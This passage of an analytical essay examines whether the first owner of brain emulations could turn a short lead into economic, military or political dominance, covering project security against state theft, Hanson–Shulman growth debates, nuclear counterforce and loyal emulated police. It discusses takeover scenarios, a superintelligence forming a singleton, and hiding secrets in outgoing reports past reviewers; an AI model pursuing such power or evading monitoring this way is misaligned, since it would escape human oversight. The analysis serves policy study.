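The opponents allow several exceptions. A map of the brain's wiring may do more good than harm if the project does not try to discover how the brain learns. An emulation of electrical activity alone might be both easy and useful. Partial emulations might be harder for AI companies to exploit than they seem. Another group, such as Flourish, might also discover the brain's learning methods first but need more time to turn them into a powerful AI. An emulation project would then have little left to reveal, and could perhaps finish quickly in secret.

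People disagree about how much would leak to AI companies. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much, because it doesn't necessarily require a better understanding of the brain's algorithms. Other critics of the sealed-project argument point out that thousands of published studies already describe the mouse cortex, so a complete wiring map would add little to what is known about how the cortex learns.

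The first owner's lead depends more on whether rival emulation projects benefit than on whether AI companies do. The argument is persuasive for the full course of research, which would take decades and involve hundreds of specialists. It is weaker for the final step, since a small group might keep one last discovery secret for months or longer. In that time, a rival that lacked scans or computers might fall far behind, but a rival that needed only that discovery could make it independently at any time.

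### Guarding against a state

RAND's 2024 report defines five levels of attacker, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use. A fourth-level operation is comparable to 100 experienced people spending a year and up to $10 million on one target. The most capable states can run more than a hundred of these a year. At the fifth level, a state commits up to $1 billion and the equivalent of a thousand specialists for several years, with expertise some years ahead of public knowledge.

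An emulation project should expect the fifth, because a thief could reasonably spend a billion dollars to steal results that would otherwise take decades of research and a scan costing at least $4 billion.

Protection against that kind of attack would change how people live as well as how they work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe networks with no connection to the outside world, shielded buildings, government-style vetting, separate suppliers for separate parts of the project, and no remote work. Staff might have to live on site and give up most travel. Nobody would have access to more than one of the most sensitive parts, which is awkward for research because discoveries often come from combining them. Some of these arrangements take years to set up. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that the system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attacks.

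The twenty experts in the RAND study worried most about people, including employees who give something away in conversation or at a conference. Most of those with a background in intelligence thought shielding and soundproofing were essential for defending against states, but some cybersecurity specialists doubted that these were worth the cost.

AI companies do not seem to have reached this standard. A proposal published by the think tank IFP calls for a national sprint toward the fifth level of security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first version of a detailed standard for AI data centres. An emulation project in the 2040s could benefit from what these companies learn.

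Emulated staff would fit into such a system more easily than human staff. They would not travel or attend social events, and the owner could keep each one in a single part of the project and erase its memory of what it had seen. But they would arrive too late to protect the discoveries that made them possible.

The owner could also make its connection to the outside very slow. At one megabit per second, a 4-petabyte template would take about a thousand years to send. But a twenty-page description of how synapses change would take less than a second, so someone would have to read every outgoing message. Even then, a clever scientist could hide the description in an ordinary-looking report.

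A sealed workforce also has less influence on the world. It can send out designs and advice, but managing factories, negotiating with customers or controlling weapons requires fast connections and, in some cases, templates stored at many sites. RAND notes that AI companies have this difficulty because their models must be available online. The owner of the first emulations would similarly have to choose between keeping them in one guarded building, mainly for research, and putting them to work across an economy and an army, at a greater risk that someone would steal one.

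## Could a short lead grow into economic dominance?

The first owner of brain emulations could rent them out across the economy or keep them working on its own research. In 2008, Hanson and Shulman argued about which it would do and whether a lead of months could turn into control of the world's economy.

In *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), Hanson expected most projects to fail within ten years, because few investors put up with losses for longer. Eventually one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, then try to make it cheaper, taking many shortcuts and checking that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson thought costs would fall easily at first, by several factors of ten, and then much more slowly. Once an emulation cost well under the wages of some profession, the project would start selling copies. The revenue would be hard to resist, even if rivals learned something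 from the sales.

Sales might grow slowly, because regulators could take months or years to approve emulations and customers would have to reorganise their work. The first project to make a faithful emulation might not be the first to sell one, and the first seller might not be the first to get costs very low. Getting costs that low would depend on thousands of small improvements and on dealings with suppliers and regulators. Hanson thought that the leader might make many trillions of dollars and that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but that neither could take over the world.

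Shulman replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that the project should keep its design to itself for a while. Once running an emulated engineer cost less than hiring a human one, the project could use copies to make emulations even cheaper. Selling early would probably end its monopoly, because intellectual property is not secure. He also thought chief executives would have little reason to hurry to market if they expected emulations to upset the economic system in which they hoped to spend their profits.

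### Emulations that make emulations cheaper

Shulman describes the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations. The hardware, *h*, is the project's stock of computers. The efficiency, *e*, is how many emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. The project adds *h* × *e* researcher-years to *s* every year, and *e* rises as *s* grows.

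How quickly this speeds up depends on how much each year of research improves efficiency, which nobody knows. Suppose that 5,000 people worked for ten years to produce the first cost-effective emulation, so *s* starts at 50,000. Suppose also that the owner starts with emulations that do the work of 100,000 researchers, and that its stock of computers stays fixed. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take.

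| How efficiency rises | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square root of research | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| In proportion to research | 4.2 months | 4.2 months | 4.2 months |
| With the square of research | 1.8 months | 1.2 months | 0.9 months |

In the first row, the easy improvements run out and progress slows, as Hanson expected. In the last row, efficiency becomes infinite after six months, so some other limit would stop its growth before then.

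If efficiency rises in proportion to research, growth is steady with any amount of hardware, and ten times as many computers make each doubling take a tenth as long. Shulman therefore went too far in writing that steady doubling would require a different relation between *e* and *s* for each amount of hardware, and that ten times as many computers would cause an immediate explosion. The distinction might not matter to a rival, since even with steady growth the doubling time would fall from 4.2 months to about 13 days.

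The size of the starting workforce matters at least as much. At the 2026 estimate of the computing power needed to run an emulation, an owner with 1% of the world's AI chips would get the work of only a hundred people. That workforce would need 500 years to do as much research as the original project did, so the owner would still depend on its human staff.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who took part in the exchange, doubted that anyone could cut costs by several factors of ten without understanding how an emulation works. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more biological detail than it needed. He may be right, but the 2026 estimate already leaves out a lot of unnecessary computation, so further savings on that scale would probably require compressing the brain's wiring.

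### Does sole knowledge pay?

Hanson called Shulman's argument a basic economic confusion. He argued that a firm good at making emulations would profit from them but wouldn't necessarily be better at finding ways to make them cheaper, and that anyone else with money could invest in research too. Yudkowsky objected that the leader would get emulated researchers at wholesale prices while rivals paid retail. Hanson replied that the true cost of using a product yourself is what you could have earned by selling it.

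Suppose an emulated engineer costs $40 an hour to run and customers will pay $100 an hour for her work. If the owner keeps her in its own laboratory, it gives up $100 an hour in revenue, the same amount a rival pays for a human engineer of the same quality. So the owner is richer than its rival, but its research is no cheaper. Hanson added that if firms gained a great advantage by buying from themselves, they would merge into large conglomerates, but that conglomerates often work better after they break up.

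This is correct if the owner can rent out as many copies as it likes at $100. But Hanson himself expected the market to take months or years to accept emulations. If customers want only 1,000 engineers in the first year and the owner can run 100,000, each of the other 99,000 costs it little more than the $40 of computing. Renting out more would also push the price down.

The rival may also be unable to hire 100,000 experts on emulation at any price, whereas the leader needs to train only one and copy it. Shulman's claim that the leader gets a much higher return on research spending therefore seems right if the leader can run many copies. If it could run only a hundred, a rival could match it by hiring another hundred people.

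### Could rivals borrow the money?

The economist James Miller, who wrote about an emulation arms race, raised a different objection. Suppose firm A has a cheap emulation design and firm B has an expensive one. A earns more per dollar invested than B, but if investors expect B to make a profit eventually, B can raise all the capital it needs. A's early profits then give it no financial advantage.

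Shulman answered that this works only if lenders expect repayment and can lend without causing the government to seize the project. A borrower that succeeded completely might also become too powerful for any court to make it pay, so its creditors would have to rely on its honour. A lender who sees a 50% chance of getting nothing back must get at least twice its money in the remaining cases to break even.

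These risks affect A as well as B, so they don't obviously favour the leader. A has more of an advantage if B needs five years to finish its design, because A may be selling emulations at a tenth of the price by then. Investors would have no reason to expect B to make a profit, and Miller's condition would fail. If B needs only a few months, investors may well fund its effort to catch up. Yudkowsky joked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". He uses "foom" to mean an AI or emulation project improving itself explosively fast.

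A leader short of computers could try to borrow them. Shulman imagined it secretly approaching a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms, and proving its claims by writing complex original text the moment they asked. Any language model can do this now, so the lenders would want better proof. A government would need lenders less, because it could assign its emulations a large share of the country's computers.

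### Why the economy might double in weeks

Hanson expects very fast growth for two kinds of reason, one of them historical. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modelled world output over two million years as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady rate. In the version he prefers, the doubling time is 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Actual output doubles about every 15 years because, in this model, the change from farming to industry is still under way. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

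A simpler version of the model, which adds the modes together, fits the data almost as well. It gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimated an economic doubling time of a week to a month, based on past growth speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. But dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so his shorter figures seem to come from the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier model.

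All these estimates rest on two or three past transitions, and researchers infer premodern output largely from rough guesses about population. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* thinks the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to ordinary argument. Growth has sped up enormously before, but this pattern is weak evidence for any particular doubling time.

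Hanson's other reason is that an economy with copyable workers could expand much faster, because factories could turn out workers as well as machines. In his 2012 talk, he said that factories can make machines quickly but nobody can produce people quickly, and that a worker with 1,000 machines gets little more done than one with 500. The IEEE Spectrum article adds that the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of making workers would fall at that faster rate too. Growing demand would then lead to more spending on better computers.

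Growth rates could easily rise by a factor of ten or more in his formal model of this, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). A factor of ten would mean a doubling time of about 18 months, not weeks. In a revised version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines are expensive at first and do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. Emulations costing $40,000 an hour would probably be limited to such jobs for a long time.

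Most forecasts for AI are much lower. RAND modelled an economy with AI agents that can copy themselves and found that it might grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster. Added to growth of 3%, that would double output roughly every ten years. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of 1.5 extra points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. People in the AI industry expect more. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* mentions a prediction of 10 to 15% a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It also mentions one of 100% from one of his researchers, but even that would only double output once a year.

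### The arithmetic of a lead

If output doubles at a steady rate, it grows over the course of a lead by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the lead time divided by the doubling time. With monthly doubling, a six-month lead allows six doublings, or a factor of 64. The table applies this formula to the doubling times above.

| Doubling time | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 1 year | Lead of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
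| 1 month | 64 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 18 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.15 |

If output doubles every month, almost any lead in the historical range would produce a huge economic advantage. If it doubles every 18 months, Hanson's more cautious estimate, the first owner's output would grow to two and a half times its original size over a two-year lead.

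A small owner may grow by a large factor and still be far from dominance. The next table shows what happens to owners of different sizes if their output doubles every month and the rest of the world doesn't grow.

| Share of world output at the start | Share after six months | Doublings needed to equal the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 10.0 |
| 1% | 39% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 88% | 3.2 |
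| 25% | 96% | 1.6 |

World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so the first row represents a firm that produces about $100 billion. After six months of very rapid growth, its output would only equal that of a mid-sized great power, and it would need about four more months to match the rest of the world. A country with the United States' current share of world output would reach that point in less than seven weeks.

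The rest of the world eventually gets emulations too. If a rival ten times the firm's size gets them six months later and grows at the same rate, the firm stays 6.4 times as large as the rival for as long as both keep growing. A fixed lead in time produces a fixed ratio in size, so the lead has to be long compared with the doubling time to outweigh a rival's larger starting size.

Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterward. One commenter pointed out that Hanson's arguments about small teams do not apply to states, which already have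 a large share of the world's research and are better at keeping secrets. The table supports this distinction between small teams and states.

### What would slow growth

A firm can double its number of emulations only by getting more computers or running them more efficiently. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 20,000 chips in the 2026 estimate need about 14 megawatts for one emulation, not counting cooling. An owner with 20 emulations would use 280 megawatts. Six doublings would raise this to 18 gigawatts, and ten would raise it to 287 gigawatts, more than half of average US electricity use. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so nobody could add them at that rate.

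Better software could allow the workforce's first few doublings without new computers, as in Shulman's scenario, where the leader also takes over existing machines. These are one-off gains, and once the leader has those machines and has made the obvious efficiency improvements, its workforce can grow only as fast as industry makes chips and electricity.

Thinking is also only part of production. Suppose half of all workers think, half work with their hands, and every product needs equal amounts of mental and manual work. If emulations did all the thinking for free and the displaced thinkers took manual jobs, output would double once and then stop growing until someone built robots. Hanson guessed in 2012 that about 80% of emulations' work would be office work, but the rest of the economy would still need buildings, food and machines.

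The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automated research might not transform the economy by itself, and a data centre full of emulated scientists is closer to that case. The scientists could design better robots, but someone would have to make the first ones in ordinary factories and test them, which can't go faster than metal wears and chemicals react.

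The researcher Tom Davidson expects that once AI can do both mental and physical work, the stock of machines and buildings will at first double about once a year. That is fast compared with anything in history, but a six-month lead would give the leader only about 1.4 times the stock of a follower growing at the same rate.

### How the gains would spread

The first owner, if it were in a hurry, would have to buy most of what it needed. It would bid for chips, electricity, land and skilled technicians, and its suppliers would raise their prices. If the only company that makes a vital part can wait six months and sell to the second owner instead, it can demand a large share of the first owner's profits.

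Outsiders who own shares, land or power stations would also grow richer. Hanson expects human wages to fall toward the cost of running a machine that does the same job, but he notes that investments would grow with the economy. In an economy that doubled every week, someone with modest savings could soon live comfortably on them.

Shulman doubted that this would protect outsiders for long. Governments and firms usually refrain from abusing other groups partly because they can trade with them or tax them. That reason disappears if people's labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive, and their savings are safe only while someone enforces their property rights. Hanson's picture therefore depends on the first owner still respecting laws it might be able to ignore. That seems a fairly safe assumption while the owner needs outside suppliers, but less so once its own machines can replace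 them.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could peacefully come to produce nearly all of the world's output, simply by growing faster. He starts from the idea that AI would let an economy turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth might then become superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last.

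When growth accelerates, a fixed lead in time becomes a widening gap in output. If one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path and eventually double every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times as large. The forum post *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares a similar effect to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch, where the first to speed up pulls away even though all pedal equally hard.

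Trade complicates this, because if all the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy than a leader with 25% of world output, and the leader could not outgrow them. Davidson concludes that the leader, alone or with its allies, would first need more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 72% of the total.

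For the leader's output to rise eightfold, it must double three times while output elsewhere stays flat. This takes three months if the leader's output doubles monthly, but four and a half years if it doubles every 18 months, which is longer than most leads in the historical record.

The leader would then have to depend less on other countries, and no country can currently make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterward, so it could threaten to end trade to get better terms, or separate gradually.

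Davidson thinks the most serious obstacle is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. They can buy a new product and take it apart, and the leader's own companies would want to sell to them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would often be most profitable when directing workers abroad. If it directed workers in German factories, for example, the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own citizens richer. He thinks such blocking could happen if a small group seized power, or if a bloc of allies set out to leave authoritarian states behind, but he is unsure that it would work.

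In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on LessWrong, a writer of the scenario *AI 2027* replied that copying happens at human speed. If the leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal, a product that foreign engineers take a year to copy will be long obsolete by the time they finish. He thought a lead of six months might let even a small country outgrow the rest, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson answered that other countries would have powerful AI of their own or could buy access to it, so they would copy faster too. They agreed that much depends on how far behind the other countries' AI is.

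Davidson also considers a single company that acquires $1 trillion of the world's roughly $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company doubled its capital every month, it would pass $400 trillion after nine months. He first thought this unlikely because he expected capital to take about a year to double. After the discussion he found it more plausible but said he would still bet against it.

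Much of this holds for any labour that can be copied. If robots could do the physical work, emulations would allow the same loop, in which output funds more labour and that labour produces more output. The owner would also still need more than half of world output, and would still face the cost of ending trade and the risk of copying. An emulation owner might be able to do without a supplier such as ASML by scanning an engineer with the relevant expertise, though a scan would cost billions and capture only what that one person knew.

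But the AI company in Davidson's scenario controls nearly all of the world's mental labour, which the first owner of emulations would not. Even if AI computing grew a thousandfold by the late 2040s, emulations running on every AI chip on Earth would do the work of only about ten million people, well under 1% of the world's workforce, based on the 2026 estimate of how much computing each emulation needs. The owner could outgrow the world only if emulations became far cheaper to run and the owner gained the use of a large country's factories and power stations.

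Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace questioned whether outgrowing the world would be enough. He wrote to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but thought a big enough economic lead would eventually produce the technology to disarm such countries.

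## Could the lead be turned into military dominance?

A state with working emulations could use them as spies, weapons designers and drone pilots as well as office workers. In a 2008 exchange with Hanson, Shulman imagined a leading nation that scans only loyal experts and fills its server farms with copies of them. Some copies take control of military robots and automated vehicles, while others watch the population closely enough to make rebellion hopeless. A foreign attack would still lead to nuclear war, as it would today. The copies do billions of person-years of research, quickly build new infrastructure, and extend their control to the rest of the planet.

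Hanson objected that this reasoning makes sense only to people who already expect a war, as he had also said about talk of a race. Shulman thought most leaders would at first plan only to disarm others and consolidate power, killing only as needed to stop anyone else from developing the same capabilities.

### What copies add to an armed force

In weapons research, copies could take over design, simulation and paperwork, but someone would still have to build and test the weapon. Suppose a ten-year programme spends four years on design and six on construction and trials. Even if design took no time, the programme would still take six years. Large systems can take longer to build. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Long construction times also slow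 the defender, who may be unable to replace a vulnerable system before the leader learns to defeat it.

Intelligence analysis needs much less construction. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy said that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. An owner of brain emulations could train one excellent analyst and assign each copy a different stretch of coast or road to watch, without building satellites or factories that rivals could see. The copies would be more useful for judgement, such as deciding which of two conflicting reports to believe, than for sorting images, which ordinary machine learning can already do far more cheaply. However, a decoy that fooled one copy would probably fool them all.

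A small workforce of emulated hackers would add little to cyber operations. A hundred of them could run about one more major operation a year, and RAND estimates that the most capable states already run more than a hundred. A workforce of 100,000 could run a thousand more. The hackers would still have to get into closed military networks and stay there unnoticed, and they couldn't rehearse on the real target because a test might look like the start of an attack. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks on a rival's nuclear command might delay its response, which would give the attacker more time to find the rival's weapons.

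Copying would also remove the need to train each drone pilot separately, but the owner would still have to build the drones. At the 2026 estimate, the chips for each emulated pilot would draw 14 megawatts, so the pilot would have to run in a distant data centre and control the drone by radio, which the enemy could jam. If twenty chips were enough, they would draw only about 14 kilowatts, and the pilot could run in a truck near the fighting, where the enemy might capture the emulation.

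Command posts suit emulations better, because staff officers mostly read, plan and give orders. Copies of one commander could run many headquarters and guess fairly well what the other copies would do, though an enemy who had studied her could also guess.

### What disarming a nuclear power requires

These abilities could be enough to defeat a state without nuclear weapons. Shulman makes the larger claim that the leader could disarm everyone else. Disarming a nuclear-armed state means removing its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

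Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview as Winter-Levy, described three ways to prevent a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the other side's weapons before launch, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build defences good enough to stop the surviving missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. Missile silos stay in one place, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and the defender may launch its missile before the attacker's warhead arrives.

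Small chances of failure add up quickly. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

Disabling the command network might not prevent retaliation either. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for the commander to open if he judges that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership.

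A government that feared a rival's emulations might build a computer program to assess the risk of attack, which could be dangerous. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a Soviet program, VRYAN, that assessed the risk of an American first strike. The program's bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put its nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise.

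Land-based missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China would arrive in about 30 minutes, travelling at up to 20 times the speed of sound. American defences could probably stop a single missile but not a large attack accompanied by decoys. Winter-Levy mentioned a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

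### Could advanced AI make a disarming strike possible?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make such a strike realistic by the mid-2030s. Pimpale thinks the requirements are physically possible but prohibitively expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by automating engineering and office work.

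The leader could then put many radar and laser satellites in orbit to look for submarines and mobile launchers. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers can detect a stationary one down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space would stop any missiles that survived the attack. More accurate weapons could also have much smaller warheads, so an attack on an arsenal might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions.

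The reduction in interceptor costs he needs may be larger than he suggests. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, and defence becomes worthwhile when the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only make the two prices equal.

Pimpale also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research, development and administration make up about 49% to 70% of their spending. If all of that work became free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper production and components, and he expects component prices to fall a great deal.

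Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive. Defenders can use decoys, jam sensors, or drive their launchers faster, and many of these measures don't require advanced technology. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick predicts that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years. An attacker also can't rehearse destroying every submarine, launcher and silo at once. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI system's assessment of where all of China's weapons were, let alone risk the country by acting on it.

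They are less confident about very rapid progress, because the outcome depends on whether the leader improves faster than its rivals adapt. For part of the Cold War, when Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea, the US Navy was quite good at tracking them, but never good enough for a complete disarming strike. A sudden improvement in analysing existing data could create a similar temporary advantage, and rivals might not notice it in time. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* also suggests that superintelligent AI might produce a "wonder weapon" that could disable an enemy's command systems.

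*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that even a false belief that a rival has such abilities could weaken deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so states are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Outsiders would find emulations just as hard to count.

Pimpale's argument applies to emulation only if emulated engineers are cheap. At $40,000 an hour, they would make satellites and interceptors more expensive. If they instead cost $40 an hour and replaced humans who cost $100 in all research, development and administration at the two rocket companies, total costs would fall by between 29% and 42%, far less than a tenfold reduction.

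Better pattern recognition doesn't require emulation, and an owner of emulation technology would probably use de novo AI for it. An emulated submarine officer might add practical knowledge that nobody had written down. The doubts about testing, decoys and construction time apply to emulations as much as to AI.

### How deterrence limits a lead

A leader doesn't need certainty to be tempted. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

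V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of acting. If I is negligible, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is at least as large as the damage. At 90%, the prize only has to be a ninth as large as the damage, and at 99%, about a hundredth.

The formula assumes that the attacker knows π, which it can't measure without attacking. It also treats success as all or nothing, whereas a strike might destroy most of an arsenal and leave the rest.

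Experts disagree about the value of destroying only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy says most academics see little use in destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has still long favoured limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader in brain emulation that accepted this view might be more willing to threaten rivals it could not fully disarm.

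### When retaliation kills 90% of the attackers

Shulman considers two powers, one made up of selfish individuals and the other of superorganisms. Each could completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would destroy 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. The selfish individuals would have a strong reason not to attack, since each would face a 90% chance of death. Members of a superorganism already accept deletion every day, and they would expect to replace the lost copies on new computers built with the spoils of war. Shulman therefore thinks the loss would be no worse for them than routine deletion and replacement, so D in the formula would be almost zero for a superorganism.

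This works only if the superorganism makes the decision. In the early years, the owner would probably be a government of ordinary people who could not be restored from storage. Their emulated advisers could still influence them, and advisers who considered 90% losses acceptable might recommend risks that the government would hate.

Retaliation could also destroy much more than 90% of the copies. Data centres are large and don't move, and a rival with a few dozen surviving warheads could aim at them and at the power stations and chip factories that support them. Even if a tenth of the computers survived, returning to the original number would take 3.3 doublings, or nearly seven years at one doubling every two years. The war might also have destroyed the industry needed to keep up that pace. Other nuclear powers could overtake the winner in the meantime. The spoils of war might not help much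 either, since a strike that completely destroyed the rival could leave few factories to seize.

Backups are easier to protect, because the owner could bury drives holding all its templates in several deep mines. The copies would lose only what they had learned since the last backup. But each copy would need thousands of working chips and enough electricity to power them before it could run again.

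Biological citizens can't come back from death, so a government that cares about them has as much reason to fear retaliation as governments do today, even if its emulations have little fear of their own deaths. A superorganism that cared only about its shared aims would still need computers to pursue them, so its rivals could try to deter it by threatening those computers instead of its population.

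Shulman's argument therefore gives more reason to think that superorganisms would tolerate ordinary military casualties than to think that they would ignore nuclear weapons. A reputation for not fearing retaliation could endanger the leader, because rivals might put their missiles on higher alert or attack first.

### Would a leader use its advantage?

During its nuclear monopoly, the United States was short of bombs as well as reluctant to use them. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes the plan for a first strike, or the threat of one, as beginning with a buildup of the arsenal. The arsenal grew from about nine bombs in mid-1946 to only about 50 two years later. An emulation owner could similarly know how to make decisive weapons years before it had enough of them.

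Winter-Levy says American leaders also didn't want to fight another war or be seen as the aggressor, and didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. These reasons would weaken if the leader in brain emulation had accurate weapons that killed few people and a military staffed by copies tested for obedience. Human officers can refuse an order they find monstrous, which gives a government some reason not to issue it.

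Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use that advantage to form a singleton. One difference is how much each would value more resources. Suppose a state with a quarter of the world's resources can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining or losing everything. If twice the resources are always twice as good, the gamble doubles the state's expected value. If value rises with the square root of resources, the state gains nothing on average, and if value rises more slowly than that, it should refuse.

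An emulation would probably share the caution and respect for rules of the person it was copied from. In this way, a group of emulations would be more like a human government than like Bostrom's superintelligence, unless the owner had chosen to emulate people who were willing to gamble.

Winning a war also doesn't guarantee control afterwards. Winter-Levy points out that the United States lost long wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its opponents. Emulated administrators and police might make an occupation easier to run, but the occupier would still need vehicles, sensors and robots on the ground.

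Commenters on KatjaGrace's post cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas as examples of a small group with better technology defeating an empire. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies contributed heavily to the Spanish victories. One then suggested that an AI could also win by advising one side in a human war. An emulation owner could try this with relatively few copies, but a nuclear power could strike the owner, which neither empire could do to Spain.

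### How large a lead each use needs

The requirements vary a great deal. The figures below are rough estimates for a great power that already has missiles, satellites and a large military.

| Use | Copies needed | Lead needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing existing intelligence | Tens of thousands | Months | Copies are few or costly |
| Attacking command networks | Thousands | One or two years | Copies are few, or too slow to react to defenders |
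| Operating drones and command posts | One for each drone or post | Several years, if the drones don't exist yet | Copies are few, slow or costly |
| Building new sensors, interceptors and missiles | Tens of thousands or more | Five to fifteen years | Copies are costly, or industry can't build the designs |
| Disarming a major nuclear power | Enough for most of the above | Probably a decade or more | Any essential part fails, or the rival adapts |

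Slowness would limit emulations less in research than in combat. An emulated designer thinking at a tenth of human speed could still produce a good design eventually, but an emulated drone pilot at that speed would crash.

At the 2026 estimate, 1% of the world's AI chips would provide a hundred workers, which is too few for any of these uses. If emulations needed far less computing power, the same chips could provide 100,000 workers, enough for their owner to greatly improve its intelligence and cyber operations within a lead of a year or two.

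The lead might be enough to disarm a state with a small, poorly hidden arsenal, if the leader already had the weapons to destroy that arsenal. Disarming Russia or China would probably also require new satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, and these would take longer to build than most technological leads have lasted. Rivals would see much of this construction and could respond with more missiles and better decoys before they had any emulations of their own.

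## Could loyal copies enforce treaties or a world government?

A leader that cannot disarm its rivals might still use copies to govern its own people more closely than any state has, or to enforce agreements that rivals currently cannot verify. Both ideas come from Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms. They assume that an owner can make any number of officials with the same tested motives and revert them before those motives change.

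### A police force from one template

Shulman imagines a government copying saved emulations billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, perhaps with one copy for every other resident. The government could use them to ban weapons of mass destruction, limit experiments on emulations, uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or run a permanent tyranny.

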